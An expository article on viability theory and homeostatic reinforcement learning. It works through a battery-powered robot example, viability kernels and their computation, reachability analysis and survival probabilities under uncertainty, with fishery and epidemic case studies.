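# Viability theory and homeostatic reinforcement learning as ways of putting survival first

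## Survival, ruin and irreversible failure in sequential decisions

Viability theory is the mathematics of systems that must stay within limits. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a neuroscience theory of where reward comes from. In this theory, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings an internal variable, such as body temperature or stored energy, closer to a preferred value.

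Both theories deal with sequences of decisions in which an action now changes which actions are possible later, and some failures are permanent. A gambler who has lost the whole stake cannot bet again, and an animal that has starved to death cannot look for food. Survival is central to both theories, but "survival first" has more than one meaning, and the different meanings lead to different decisions when gaining something valuable requires risking death. An AI agent whose mistakes nobody can undo may also have to choose whether to take such a risk.

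### States, rewards and discounting

Such problems are usually described in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Most of the terms below come from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

At each time step the agent is in some state and picks an action, then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The state must include everything about the past that still affects the future. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards, meaning the average sum over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

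A plain sum can be infinite. A reward of 1 at every step, for ever, has no finite total. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent then maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 also limits how much an endless future can be worth. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

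The value function gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on under the best policy. It obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maximum over actions of the expected value of [r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. The value of a state therefore depends on the values of the states the agent can reach from it.

An absorbing state leads only to itself. Sutton and Barto use one with zero reward to represent the end of a game or trial, and death or destruction can be represented the same way. The state's value is 0 because it yields no further reward, but 0 can be better than the value of carrying on. For example, designers often give a maze-running robot a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes, to make it hurry. If such a robot could not reach an exit but could break down, its best policy would be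 to break down, because that would end the penalties.

### A robot, a charger and a prize

A small example shows the difficulty. A robot is on a line of nine positions, numbered 0 to 8. At each step it moves one position left or right, or stands still. A step that ends at position 0, where there is a charger, fills the battery to its capacity of 6 units. A step that ends anywhere else uses 1 unit, even if the robot stands still. If the battery reaches 0, the robot fails permanently, which makes failure an absorbing state. A prize lies at position 4.

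The state here is a pair, position and battery charge. Position alone would not do, since a robot at position 3 with 3 units left has a quite different future from a robot at position 3 with 2. Suppose the robot leaves the charger and heads straight for the prize:

| Steps taken | Position | Battery | Steps needed to get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
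| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

At position 3 the robot has just enough charge to get home, using its last unit on the step that reaches the charger. One step further on, it has the prize but is four steps from the charger with 2 units of charge. If it turns back at once, it fails at position 2. If it does anything else, it fails just as soon, somewhere else. For a short while the robot is doomed, meaning that it has not yet failed but every course of action ends in failure.

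The fatal step was the one from position 3 to position 4. An alarm that looked only at the battery would not have caught it, because 2 units are plenty at position 1 and just enough at position 2. (A robot that pressed on past the prize would run flat on reaching position 6, so it is never at 7 or 8 unless somebody puts it there.)

### Why maximising reward can cost the robot its life

Whether the robot should go depends on its rewards. Let it earn 1 for every step that it ends in working order, and let the prize pay an amount P, once. Staying at the charger for ever is then worth 1/(1 − γ). The trip pays 1 for each of the five steps before the failure, plus the prize, which arrives with the fourth step and so counts for γ³P. Comparing the two totals, the trip wins whenever

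P > γ²/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, the threshold is 8.1. A robot with that discount factor and a possible prize of 10 values the trip at about 11.4 and staying at home at 10, so it goes and is lost. With γ at 0.99, the threshold rises to about 98 and the same robot stays at home. The threshold is finite for any discount factor below 1, so a large enough prize will always lead the robot to choose a trip that destroys it. The robot can make this choice without any error in reasoning, because even when it foresees the failure, it values the steps it gives up less than the prize.

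The conflict arises only when the reward includes something besides survival. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a cart must keep a hinged pole from falling over. The designer can give a reward of 1 for every step without a failure, or −1 for each failure and 0 otherwise. Either way, the best policy keeps the pole up for as long as possible. Under the second scheme, with discounting, a failure K steps ahead counts as −γ^(K−1), which is smaller than 0.006 in magnitude for γ = 0.9 and a failure 50 steps ahead. This small weight does no harm when avoiding failure is the only goal, but an immediate reward of 0.01 for something else would outweigh the failure.

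The trade is harder to see when failure happens by chance. Sutton and Barto also describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office and whose battery is either high or low. Searching on a low battery may run it flat, in which case somebody rescues and recharges it. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. If the risk per search is small enough, the best policy is to keep searching on a low battery and never go back to recharge. A robot that follows this policy is certain to run flat eventually. If nobody could rescue it, the calculation would have the same form, with a larger loss in place of the 3.

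### Ashby's essential variables

The idea that living things survive by holding certain quantities within limits is much older than reinforcement learning. *Homeostasis and Health* (Bich and Menatti, 2025) traces it from the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who wrote of the constancy of the body's "internal environment", to Walter Cannon, who introduced the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby then defined survival as keeping those quantities within their limits.

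In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted to tell a live animal from a dead one by observation alone. Some bodily variables hardly matter for this. A man whose hair goes from 4 inches to 1 is unharmed, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for those that matter most for survival and are closely linked to one another. For example, once a rat's pulse has stopped, its breathing stops and its temperature falls to that of the room. His method for finding these variables was to start animals of one species from many different conditions and observe which large deviations fade and which grow until the animal has become something very different from what it was.

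Ashby defined survival as a line of behaviour taking no essential variable outside given limits, and he called behaviour adaptive if it keeps those variables within the limits. A kitten new to fires may walk straight into one, but an experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up, which keeps its skin at a tolerable temperature. For the robot on the line, the only essential variable is the battery's charge. The analysis would be the same if the battery were outside the robot. Ashby was willing to treat parts of the body as the brain's environment, and Sutton and Barto likewise place muscles and skeleton outside the agent because the agent cannot change them at will.

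Ashby held that such regulation promotes survival but does not guarantee it, since an infection may be too virulent or a famine too severe. He also wondered whether survival could be the only test of good adaptation, asking whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He thought the question hard and limited his claim mainly to simpler creatures.

Viability theory, like Ashby's work, treats survival as staying within limits. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, in *Overview and Organization* (2011), dates the theory to 1976 and to an attempt to translate the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. "Chance" became a system that can move in more than one way from the same state, and "necessity" became a set of constraints that it must never violate, homeostasis among them. Each state in Ashby's systems has a single future,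 but once there are several, one has to ask whether any of them stays inside the limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, described regulation by the distance of the body's state from a set point and defined reward as a reduction of a function of that distance. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the choice of reward to the designer, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. Both theories descend from Ashby only indirectly. Aubin and the two neuroscientists credit Bernard and Cannon, on whose work Ashby also drew, and Keramati and Gutkin cite Ashby only for a later paper on regulators as models of what they regulate. Both theories share Ashby's concern with regulation, but viability theory distinguishes only between states inside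 and outside the limits, while homeostatic reinforcement learning measures how far a state is from a set point.

### Three meanings of "survival first"

A **hard constraint**, as in viability theory, rules out failure altogether. In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982) had in mind biological and social systems that have no aims and do not try to optimise anything, but must meet the minimal requirement of staying "alive". They contrasted this with optimal control, which steers a system to maximise some criterion and, in their view, presupposes a decision maker with perfect knowledge of the future. An agent under a hard constraint discards every policy that can lead to failure, then chooses among the rest by any standard. The robot, starting from the charger, never goes past position 3, however large the prize.

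The constraint cannot guide the agent's choice when no policy satisfies it. Suppose the robot stood still for one step on its way out and is now at position 3 with 2 units left. It can no longer survive, and the constraint gives it no guidance about what to do with its last two steps. An agent whose every action carries some tiny chance of failure has the same problem from the start.

**Strict priority** always ranks the policies. The agent compares them by how well they protect survival and considers other goals only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. At the charger, this gives the same result as the hard constraint. The results differ at position 3 with 2 units, where the robot will fail in two steps whatever it does. Every policy ties on survival there, so under strict priority the robot should step right and take the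 prize.

Under uncertainty, an agent that gives survival strict priority must give up any prize, however large, to lower its probability of failure by one in a million. Animals do not seem to behave this way. Keramati and Gutkin themselves observe that parents can sacrifice their physiological stability, and with it their survival, for their offspring.

A **heavy weight** makes survival one term in a sum, usually by way of a large penalty for failure. If failing costs the robot an amount C, the prize is worth dying for whenever

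P > γ²(1/(1 − γ) + C).

With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 100 raises the threshold from 8.1 to 89.1, but the agent will still give up survival for a large enough reward. Where outcomes are uncertain, the size of the penalty determines how much risk of failure the agent will accept for a given gain. Counting only the gain and the penalty, an agent that stands to gain 10 and to lose 1,000 will accept a 0.9 per cent chance of failure. If it sets out to take that risk a hundred times, it has about a 60 per cent chance of failing.

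An observer may not be able to tell from an agent's behaviour which of the three it has. With γ at 0.9 and a prize of 10, a penalty of only 3 keeps the robot at home, just as a hard constraint would, but the robot sets out if the prize rises to 11.

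## The viability kernel, the set of states from which survival remains possible

Viability theory separates doomed states, such as the robot's at position 4 with 2 units of charge, from those that still leave a way to survive. It begins with a constraint set K, which contains the states that count as acceptable. For the robot, K contains every state with some charge in the battery. The viability kernel of K is

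Viab(K) = {x in K : some control keeps the trajectory in K for all t ≥ 0}

In words, the viability kernel is the set of states x in K from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K forever. A control here is a full course of action, with a choice for every moment, and the trajectory is the resulting path of states. *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) applies this definition to a car on a hilly road with a cliff at each end.

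A state belongs to the kernel if at least one course of action from it keeps the system safe indefinitely, even if every other course ends in failure. A state from which the system can survive for at most a million steps is outside the kernel. The formula assumes that the agent's choices alone determine what happens, so it has to change if wind or chance can also affect the path.

Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, single out two extreme cases. If the kernel is the whole of K, they call K viable, and every acceptable state is also a safe one. If the kernel is empty, they call K a repeller, because the system will leave it from any starting point. The robot's constraint set would become a repeller if the charger broke down for good. With a working charger, the kernel is somewhere between the two extremes, and the states in K but outside the kernel are the doomed ones.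 (*Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the term "unviable".)

### Finding the kernel by deleting states

Nobody can check every endless future one by one. In 1994 the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre published an algorithm that needs to look only one step ahead at a time. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, give it in this form for systems that move in steps:

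K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = {x in Kₙ : at least one action leads from x to a state in Kₙ}

The first pass deletes the states whose every action leads straight to failure. The second pass deletes the states whose every action leads to failure or to a state deleted in the first pass, and so on. The states that remain after n passes are those from which the system can last at least n more steps. The algorithm stops when a pass deletes nothing, or when nothing is left.

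The result is exactly the kernel. Each state in the kernel has an action that leads to a state in the kernel, so no pass deletes it. Once a pass deletes nothing, every remaining state has an action that leads to a remaining state, so the system can stay among them forever. If the number of states is finite, the algorithm stops, since every pass except the last removes at least one.

The robot has 49 states that are not failures. Each of the eight positions away from the charger has six possible battery levels, and the charger adds one state because the battery is always full there. (Some of these states, such as a full battery at position 5, arise only if somebody puts the robot there.) A robot with 1 unit left survives only if its next step reaches the charger, which is possible only from position 1, so the first pass deletes battery level 1 at positions 2 to 8. The second pass deletes battery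 level 2 at positions 3 to 8, because a robot there can move only to states that the first pass deleted. Each later pass removes the next battery level in the same way.

| Pass | Battery level | Positions deleted | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 49 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 8 | 42 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 to 8 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 to 8 | 31 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 to 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 to 8 | 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 and 8 | 22 |

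A seventh pass deletes nothing, so the kernel consists of the charger and every state in which the battery level is at least the distance to the charger. Failure is unavoidable from more than half of the states that have not yet failed. The farthest safe round trip from the charger is to position 3, one step short of the prize.

### Which actions keep survival possible

The kernel can be used to work out which actions are safe in each state, and Aubin and colleagues call the resulting assignment the regulation map. For the robot, it depends only on the spare charge, which is the battery level minus the distance to the charger. A step towards the charger leaves the spare charge unchanged, because the battery level and the distance both fall by 1. Standing still reduces the spare charge by 1, and a step away from the charger reduces it by 2. With 2 or more units to spare, the robot may take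 any action. With 1 unit, it may stand still or step towards the charger, and with none it must step towards the charger.

The robot has 65 possible moves across the 22 states of the kernel, and 17 of them lead to failure or to a doomed state. A safety filter, a component that checks an agent's proposed actions, would have to block those 17 moves. One of them is the step from position 3 to position 4 with 3 units of charge.

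Outside the kernel, every course of action ends in failure, but some may take longer than others. The exit time of a state is the longest time the system can stay in K starting from that state, and it is infinite inside the kernel. Aubin and colleagues compute it for a ship among obstacles, as the longest time before the ship sinks. For the robot, the deletion algorithm gives the exit time as a by-product. If the algorithm deletes a state in pass 2, the robot fails on its second step from that state, as it does after taking the prize.

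The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which the system can reach the target in finite time without leaving K on the way. The robot's kernel is the capture basin of the charger, because the battery runs down everywhere else and the robot survives only by returning to the charger.

The capture basin of the prize differs from the kernel, but it also contains the charger, since a robot that starts there reaches position 4 with 2 units left. From the charger, the robot can therefore either survive or get the prize, but not both. The states that allow both are those from which the robot can stay inside the kernel all the way to the prize. There are only nine, including position 2 with a full battery, and the robot cannot reach any of them from the charger.

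### The boundary in continuous time

Many systems change continuously, and for them the one-step test needs a substitute. Well inside K, the system can move in any direction for a short while without leaving. At the edge, at least one of the available velocities must point into K or along its boundary. This is the tangency condition. Aubin and Cellina state it by means of the distance d from K. A velocity v passes the test at a state x if

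lim inf (as h → 0⁺) of d(x + hv, K)/h = 0

After moving from x at velocity v for a short time h, the system is at x + hv. Under the condition, this point may lie outside K, provided that its distance from K can be made negligible compared with h by choosing h small enough. A velocity along a smoothly curved edge meets the condition because the distance grows only like h², whereas a velocity pointing straight out of K violates it because the distance grows in proportion to h.

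The central result is the Viability Theorem, which applies when K includes its own boundary and the system's possible velocities vary regularly enough from state to state. Under these conditions, the system can stay in K forever from every starting state in K if and only if each state in K has an available velocity that passes this local test. If a set fails the test at some state, its kernel is its largest closed subset that passes the test at every state. In continuous time, the regulation map assigns to each state the controls whose velocities pass the test.

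Aubin and Frankowska (1989), in *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions*, work through a small economic example. The consumption x of a scarce good grows in proportion to its own size, and a price u slows it down:

x′ = ax − u

Consumption must stay between 0 and b, and the price cannot be negative. While consumption is strictly between its limits, any allowed price is acceptable for the moment. When consumption reaches b, the price must be at least ab, or consumption will exceed the limit. If the price can jump to any allowed level, the whole range from 0 to b is viable.

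The result changes if the price can rise or fall only at a limited rate c. The current price then becomes part of the state, and some combinations of consumption and price are doomed. If the price is zero, the highest level of consumption from which the limit is still avoidable is

(c/a²)(1 − e^(−a²b/c))

With a, b and c all equal to 1, the threshold is about 0.63. If consumption exceeds that level while the price is still zero, even the fastest possible price rise will not stop it from passing the limit of 1. If the price can move only half as fast, the threshold drops to about 0.43. Aubin and Frankowska call such a threshold a "last warning". Similarly, a car can still be some distance from a wall but already unable to brake in time.

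*The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) describes the same structure in a model of a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Too much phosphorus turns the water murky, too little use of it makes farming unprofitable, and a manager can cut the inflow only at a limited rate. When only some of the acceptable states are viable, one edge of the kernel consists of states in which the manager must immediately start cutting the inflow at the maximum rate. Beyond that edge, the water may still be clear and the farms profitable, but no policy can keep them that way.

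### A lobster fishery in the Bay of Biscay

In *Defining viable recovery paths toward sustainable fisheries*, Martinet, Thébaud and Doyen (2007) computed a kernel for the Norway lobster (*Nephrops*) fishery in the Bay of Biscay. The state in their model consists of the size of the stock and the number of vessels. Each year, managers choose how many days each vessel spends at sea and how many vessels join or leave the fleet. The stock then grows through natural reproduction, which slows as the stock nears the maximum the ecosystem can support, and shrinks by the amount caught.

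The constraint set covers biology, economics and employment. The stock must be at least 5,000 tonnes, each vessel must make a profit of at least 130,000 euros a year, and the fleet must have at least 100 vessels. The fleet can grow or shrink by at most 10 vessels a year.

By the model's estimates, the stock reached its lowest point in 1994, at about 14,000 tonnes. That was nearly three times the biological minimum, but profit per vessel was only 78,000 euros, and the fishery was outside the kernel. It entered the kernel in 1996, which means that some series of decisions would have satisfied every constraint from then on. The fishery's actual decisions did not, and profits remained too low for a time. By 2003, the fishery met all the constraints, with 235 vessels, an average profit of 165,000 euros per vessel and a stock of about 18,600 tonnes.

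Unlike the robot with its flat battery, the fishery could recover after leaving the constraint set. Martinet and colleagues therefore also looked for the recovery path that breaks the constraints for the fewest years. They caution that their model leaves out the animals' ages and the uncertain number of young each year, which limits its use for setting policy.

### Why kernels are hard to compute

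The fishery and the robot each have two state variables, few enough that one can cover a continuous range of states with a grid of points and run the deletion algorithm on it. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993) proved in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* that suitable approximations of this kind converge to the true kernel as they become finer.

A kernel computed on a grid can be wrong however fine the grid is. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that the computed kernel may include unsafe states, which is more dangerous than leaving out safe ones when the purpose is to guarantee survival. Monnet and colleagues avoid this error by working with small boxes of states instead of points. Their program proves that a box is inside the kernel, proves that it is outside, or leaves it undecided.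 This took 1 hour and 23 minutes on an ordinary processor for the car on the hilly road, whose state consists of only a position and a speed.

The larger obstacle is the number of state variables. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a grid with 101 points per variable. Two variables need 10,201 grid points, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion, which would take several terabytes to store even with a single number at each point. A robot arm has at least two variables per joint, its position and speed, so an arm with six joints would need about 10²⁴ points.

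Faster computers have only slightly raised the number of variables that grid methods can handle. Maidens and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four in 2013, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts it at six on standard hardware. Each added variable multiplies the work by the number of grid points per variable, so with about 100 points per variable, a computer a hundred times as powerful can handle roughly one more variable.

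Some systems have enough structure that their kernels can be computed without a grid. Maidens and colleagues do this for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state variables plus the effect of the control. They represent sets of states by simple shapes such as ellipsoids and calculate how those shapes move. They computed kernels for a six-variable model of the anaesthetic propofol in children and a 20-variable model of heat conduction. Their approximations are conservative, leaving out some viable states. Ellipsoids are fast to compute with but lose accuracy, and more exact shapes with flat faces became impractical beyond four variables.

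Occasionally the kernel can be written as a formula. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) derives one for a class of ecosystems with harvesting and applies it to anchovy and hake off Peru. The constraints include minimums of 7 million tonnes for the anchovy stock and 2 million tonnes for the annual anchovy catch. In the model, the starting state was inside the kernel, so managers could in theory have kept both species and both catches above their minimums through the anchovy collapse of the 1970s. Every later state in the data violated at least one constraint. For systems without such a formula, researchers also train neural networks to approximate the kernel, as in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

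### Aubin's case against optimisation

Aubin did not intend viability theory to be another technique for finding the best course of action. Aubin and Cellina argue that optimal control requires a decision maker who knows the future and chooses the whole path once and for all at the start. A species or an economy that nobody steers has no such decision maker. It can only be opportunistic, limiting itself to moves that allow it to continue.

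Aubin and colleagues therefore prefer rules that use information about the present, and sometimes the past, but no forecasts. One is the "inertia principle", under which a controller leaves the control unchanged for as long as it works. In the consumption example, the price stays constant until consumption reaches the last-warning level for that price, then starts to rise.

The argument has some force as an account of evolution or markets, but it is weaker as an objection to optimisation by an artificial agent. Such an agent does have something controlling it, and a reinforcement learning policy does not fix a path in advance, since it picks each action according to the agent's current state. Finding the kernel also requires considerable knowledge about the future. To rule out the step to position 4, the robot's designer must know how fast the battery drains and where the charger is, and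 must assume that neither will ever change. The designer does not need to know the size of the prize.

The two approaches are also connected mathematically. In *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, Aubin and Frankowska (1995) showed that a standard optimisation problem, minimising total discounted cost over an endless future, is itself a viability problem. Suppose the agent pays every cost from a bank account that earns interest at the discount rate and must never go below zero. The lowest possible total discounted cost from each state is then the smallest opening balance that lets the agent stay out of debt forever. When the balance is added to the system as an extra variable, the optimal cost is therefore the lower edge of the viability kernel.

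The remaining part of Aubin's contrast is that optimisation normally looks for one best course of action, while viability theory looks for all the acceptable ones. *Viability Theory* (2018), from the French research institute Irstea, presents this as an advantage for environmental policy, on the grounds that having a whole set of satisfactory solutions makes it easier for people with different interests to agree.

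### What the kernel leaves open

The kernel does not rank the states or policies inside it. A robot that stays at the charger forever is viable, and so is one that travels to position 3 and back endlessly. Any judgement that one is more useful than the other needs a separate criterion, such as a reward that the robot maximises using only the actions in the regulation map.

Membership in the kernel also doesn't measure how easy survival is. At position 1 with 5 units of charge, the robot can waste several steps and still survive, while at position 3 with 3 units a single wasted step is fatal, yet both states are in the kernel. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, found the same problem when comparing two simple models of a running leg, one a straight spring and the other with a springy joint. The state was the runner's height at the top of each hop, and the action was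 the angle at which the leg would land. Both models had the same viable heights, but the jointed leg could land safely at a much wider range of angles. To see the difference, Heim and Spröwitz had to compute the set of safe state-action pairs, using a version of the deletion algorithm that removes pairs.

The theory also takes the constraint set as given, and changing that set can change the kernel a great deal. Suppose the robot's owner wants a reserve and requires at least 2 units of charge whenever the robot is away from the charger. The kernel then shrinks from 22 states to 16, and the farthest position the robot can safely visit drops from 3 to 2. In their study of the Bay of Biscay fishery, Martinet and colleagues say they set the minimum of 100 vessels arbitrarily, and a different number would have changed which states of the fishery counted as viable. Anything the constraints leave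 out is unprotected. If the robot's wheels damaged the floor at position 2 on every trip, the kernel would be the same, because the constraints cover only the battery.

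## Viability when outcomes are uncertain

The robot's 22 safe states are safe only if every move works. Suppose each move has a 10 per cent chance of slipping, which leaves the robot where it was but still uses a unit of charge. A slip at the charger does no harm, because the robot ends the step there and recharges fully. Anywhere else, each unit of charge allows one attempt at a step, and the robot reaches the charger only if enough attempts succeed.

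From position 3 with 3 units, all three attempts must succeed, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729. From position 2 with 4 units, the robot can slip twice and still get home, so its probability of success is 0.9963. If the robot attempts a thousand such returns and the slips are independent, the chance that every return succeeds is about 2.5 per cent.

| Robot turns back at | Battery | Chance of getting home | Chance that 1,000 returns all succeed |
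|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 5 | 0.99999 | 99.0% |
| Position 2 | 4 | 0.9963 | 2.5% |
| Position 3 | 3 | 0.729 | practically zero |

If the robot can slip, the same actions can end well or badly, so the definition of the viability kernel has to specify which outcomes count.

### Guarantees against every possible outcome

The strictest answer is that all of them count. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, uses the word "tyche", after the Greek goddess of chance, for an influence that nobody controls and that follows no statistical pattern. If tyches alone drive a system, the natural question is whether every possible future is safe. The invariance kernel contains the states for which the answer is yes:

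Inv(K) = {x in K : every trajectory from x stays in K for all t ≥ 0}

A state belongs to the viability kernel if at least one trajectory starting there always stays within the constraints. The invariance kernel requires this of every trajectory. For a robot that wanders at random, the invariance kernel is empty, because even if it starts at the charger, it might wander away and drain its battery.

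Most agents control part of what happens, and for them Aubin defines the tychastic or guaranteed viability kernel as the set of states from which some choice of controls keeps the system in K whatever the tyches turn out to be. The agent generally needs a policy that responds to the current state, because a fixed list of moves can fail. For example, a robot that follows a fixed list of two steps out and two steps back will end up short of the charger if it slips once on the way home.

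The deletion algorithm now keeps a state in each pass only if the state has an action whose possible outcomes are all remaining states. For the slipping robot, the first pass deletes battery level 1 at all eight positions away from the charger, including position 1, where the robot might slip on the last step home. Each later pass deletes the next battery level. After six passes, 48 of the original 49 states are gone and only the charger remains, so the only policy that guarantees survival is never to leave it.

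The kernel would be the same if the probability of a slip were one in a billion, because the guarantee depends on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. Requiring survival with probability 1 is often equivalent to requiring survival under every possible outcome. *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems*, a later chapter of the same book, applies a theorem of Stroock and Varadhan to systems with continuous random noise. Under certain conditions, such a system survives with probability 1 exactly when a related system survives every disturbance, however large.

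Designers can avoid such a strict result by limiting the disturbances they plan for. If the robot never slips more than twice between visits to the charger, it can always travel to position 2 and back, but this guarantee doesn't cover a third slip. From position 2 with 4 units, the chance of one before the robot gets back to the charger is 0.0037, which equals the risk of failure in the table.

Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2017), in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, examined the effect of such limits in a model of the 2013 dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia. Each day, officials choose how much to fumigate against mosquitoes, and the share of infected people must stay below a cap for 60 days. Infection rates may vary daily within fixed ranges. Wider ranges can only shrink the kernel, and the kernel computed without uncertainty proved highly sensitive to this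 variation. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara describe planning for every scenario as "totally risk averse".

### A game between control and disturbance

In a worst-case analysis, an agent's survival can depend on whether it acts before or after seeing the disturbance. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) gives an example in which the state is a whole number that must stay at −1, 0 or 1. At each step, the agent adds or subtracts 1, and a disturbance adds −1, 0 or 1. If the agent has to choose first, the worst disturbances push the state out of bounds within two steps. If the agent can see each disturbance before choosing, it can keep the state in bounds forever from any of the three starting values.

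Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard method for computing guaranteed safe sets in continuous time, treats control and disturbance as players in a game. It gives the disturbance an advantage by letting it depend on the control's present choice, though not on its future choices. For an aircraft, this means the guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust of wind for anything the pilot does. As Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, it does not mean that the gust really reacts to the pilot.

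The method starts from a margin m(x), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical choice. A trajectory's score is the smallest margin along it, so a single moment of failure makes the score negative. The guaranteed margin M(x) is the score from state x when the control does its best and the disturbance is as bad as possible. For a system that moves in steps, it follows from a recursion:

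M₀(x) = m(x)

Mₙ₊₁(x) = the smaller of m(x) and [maximum over actions of the minimum over disturbances of Mₙ(x′)]

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Its central term is

max over controls a, min over disturbances b, of ∇M · f(x, a, b)

where f is the velocity of the system and ∇M is the gradient of M. Their product is the rate at which motion through the state space raises the guaranteed margin.

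According to Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, a positive M means that the control can keep the system within its limits for the whole period despite the worst disturbance, while a negative M means that some disturbance strategy will push the system outside them whatever the control does. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart, with one as the control and the other as the disturbance. Their "effective" unsafe set contains every state from which the second aircraft can force a loss of separation, including states where the aircraft are already too close and states where they are still far enough apart but the first cannot guarantee that they will stay so.

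*Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to an endless future by discounting later margins. No gain can offset a distant failure, as it could with discounted rewards, because the formula takes a minimum instead of a sum. With suitable settings, the value is 0 throughout the guaranteed kernel and negative outside it, for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The later the failure, the closer the value is to 0, but it stays negative.

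### Survival with a required probability

If the probabilities of the disturbances are known, the agent can aim for a high chance of survival instead of a guarantee. Doyen and De Lara define the stochastic viability kernel for a horizon of T steps and a confidence level β, such as 90 or 99 per cent:

Viab_β = {x : some policy keeps the state in K for T steps with probability at least β}

The best achievable probability follows from a recursion much like the Bellman equation, but without rewards or discounting. Let Pₙ(x) be the highest probability of staying in K for n more steps. P₀ is 1 in K and 0 outside it. For a state in K,

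Pₙ₊₁(x) = maximum over actions of the expected value of Pₙ(x′)

and outside K it is 0. The kernel contains the states whose probability over T steps is at least β. If there are only countably many scenarios and each has some chance of occurring, setting β to 1 gives back the guaranteed kernel for that horizon.

The slipping robot can stay at the charger once it gets there, so for any horizon of six steps or more, its best chance of survival is its best chance of reaching the charger. With β at 0.5, the kernel contains the same 22 states as when the robot never slipped. With β at 0.99, it contains 11 states, and with β at 1, it contains only the charger.

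Chance can take an agent out of a stochastic kernel, even though it could always remain in an ordinary one. At position 2 with 4 units, the robot is inside the 0.99 kernel. If it slips once, it has 3 units left and a 0.972 chance of getting home, so it is outside. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) considers a stricter requirement, that from every state in a set the agent must have at least a given probability of staying in the set forever. For the robot, any required probability above 0.9 again leaves only the charger. This is because any larger set has a lowest battery level away from the charger, and a single slip at that level takes the robot out of the set.

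Risk also accumulates in Doyen and De Lara's example with three states. Suppose that disturbances of +1 and −1 each have a 1 per cent chance at every step. Starting from 0, the best policy survives 40 steps with a probability of about 82 per cent. (Doyen and De Lara give 67 per cent, but their calculation treats an undisturbed step from 0 as ending at 0, when their rule moves the state to −1 or 1.)

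### Why a constant hazard rules out surviving forever

If an agent's chance of failing at each step is at least h, its chance of surviving T steps is at most (1 − h)^T. For any h above zero, this limit falls towards zero as T grows. If the chance of failing is exactly one in a million at each step, the chance of surviving a million steps is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten million is less than 0.005 per cent.

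Surviving forever has a positive probability only if the hazard eventually disappears or shrinks fast enough. The hazard disappears if the system reaches a safe region that it never leaves. In that case, as *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) explains, the probability of surviving forever is the probability of reaching the region safely. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states that, for a closed and bounded safe set, the chance of staying in the set forever is zero from every starting state if and only if the set contains no such region.

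The charger is such a region for the robot, as long as it stays there. The robot can make ten trips and then stay at the charger, with a good chance of lasting forever. But if it never stops making trips to position 1, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it is certain to fail eventually.

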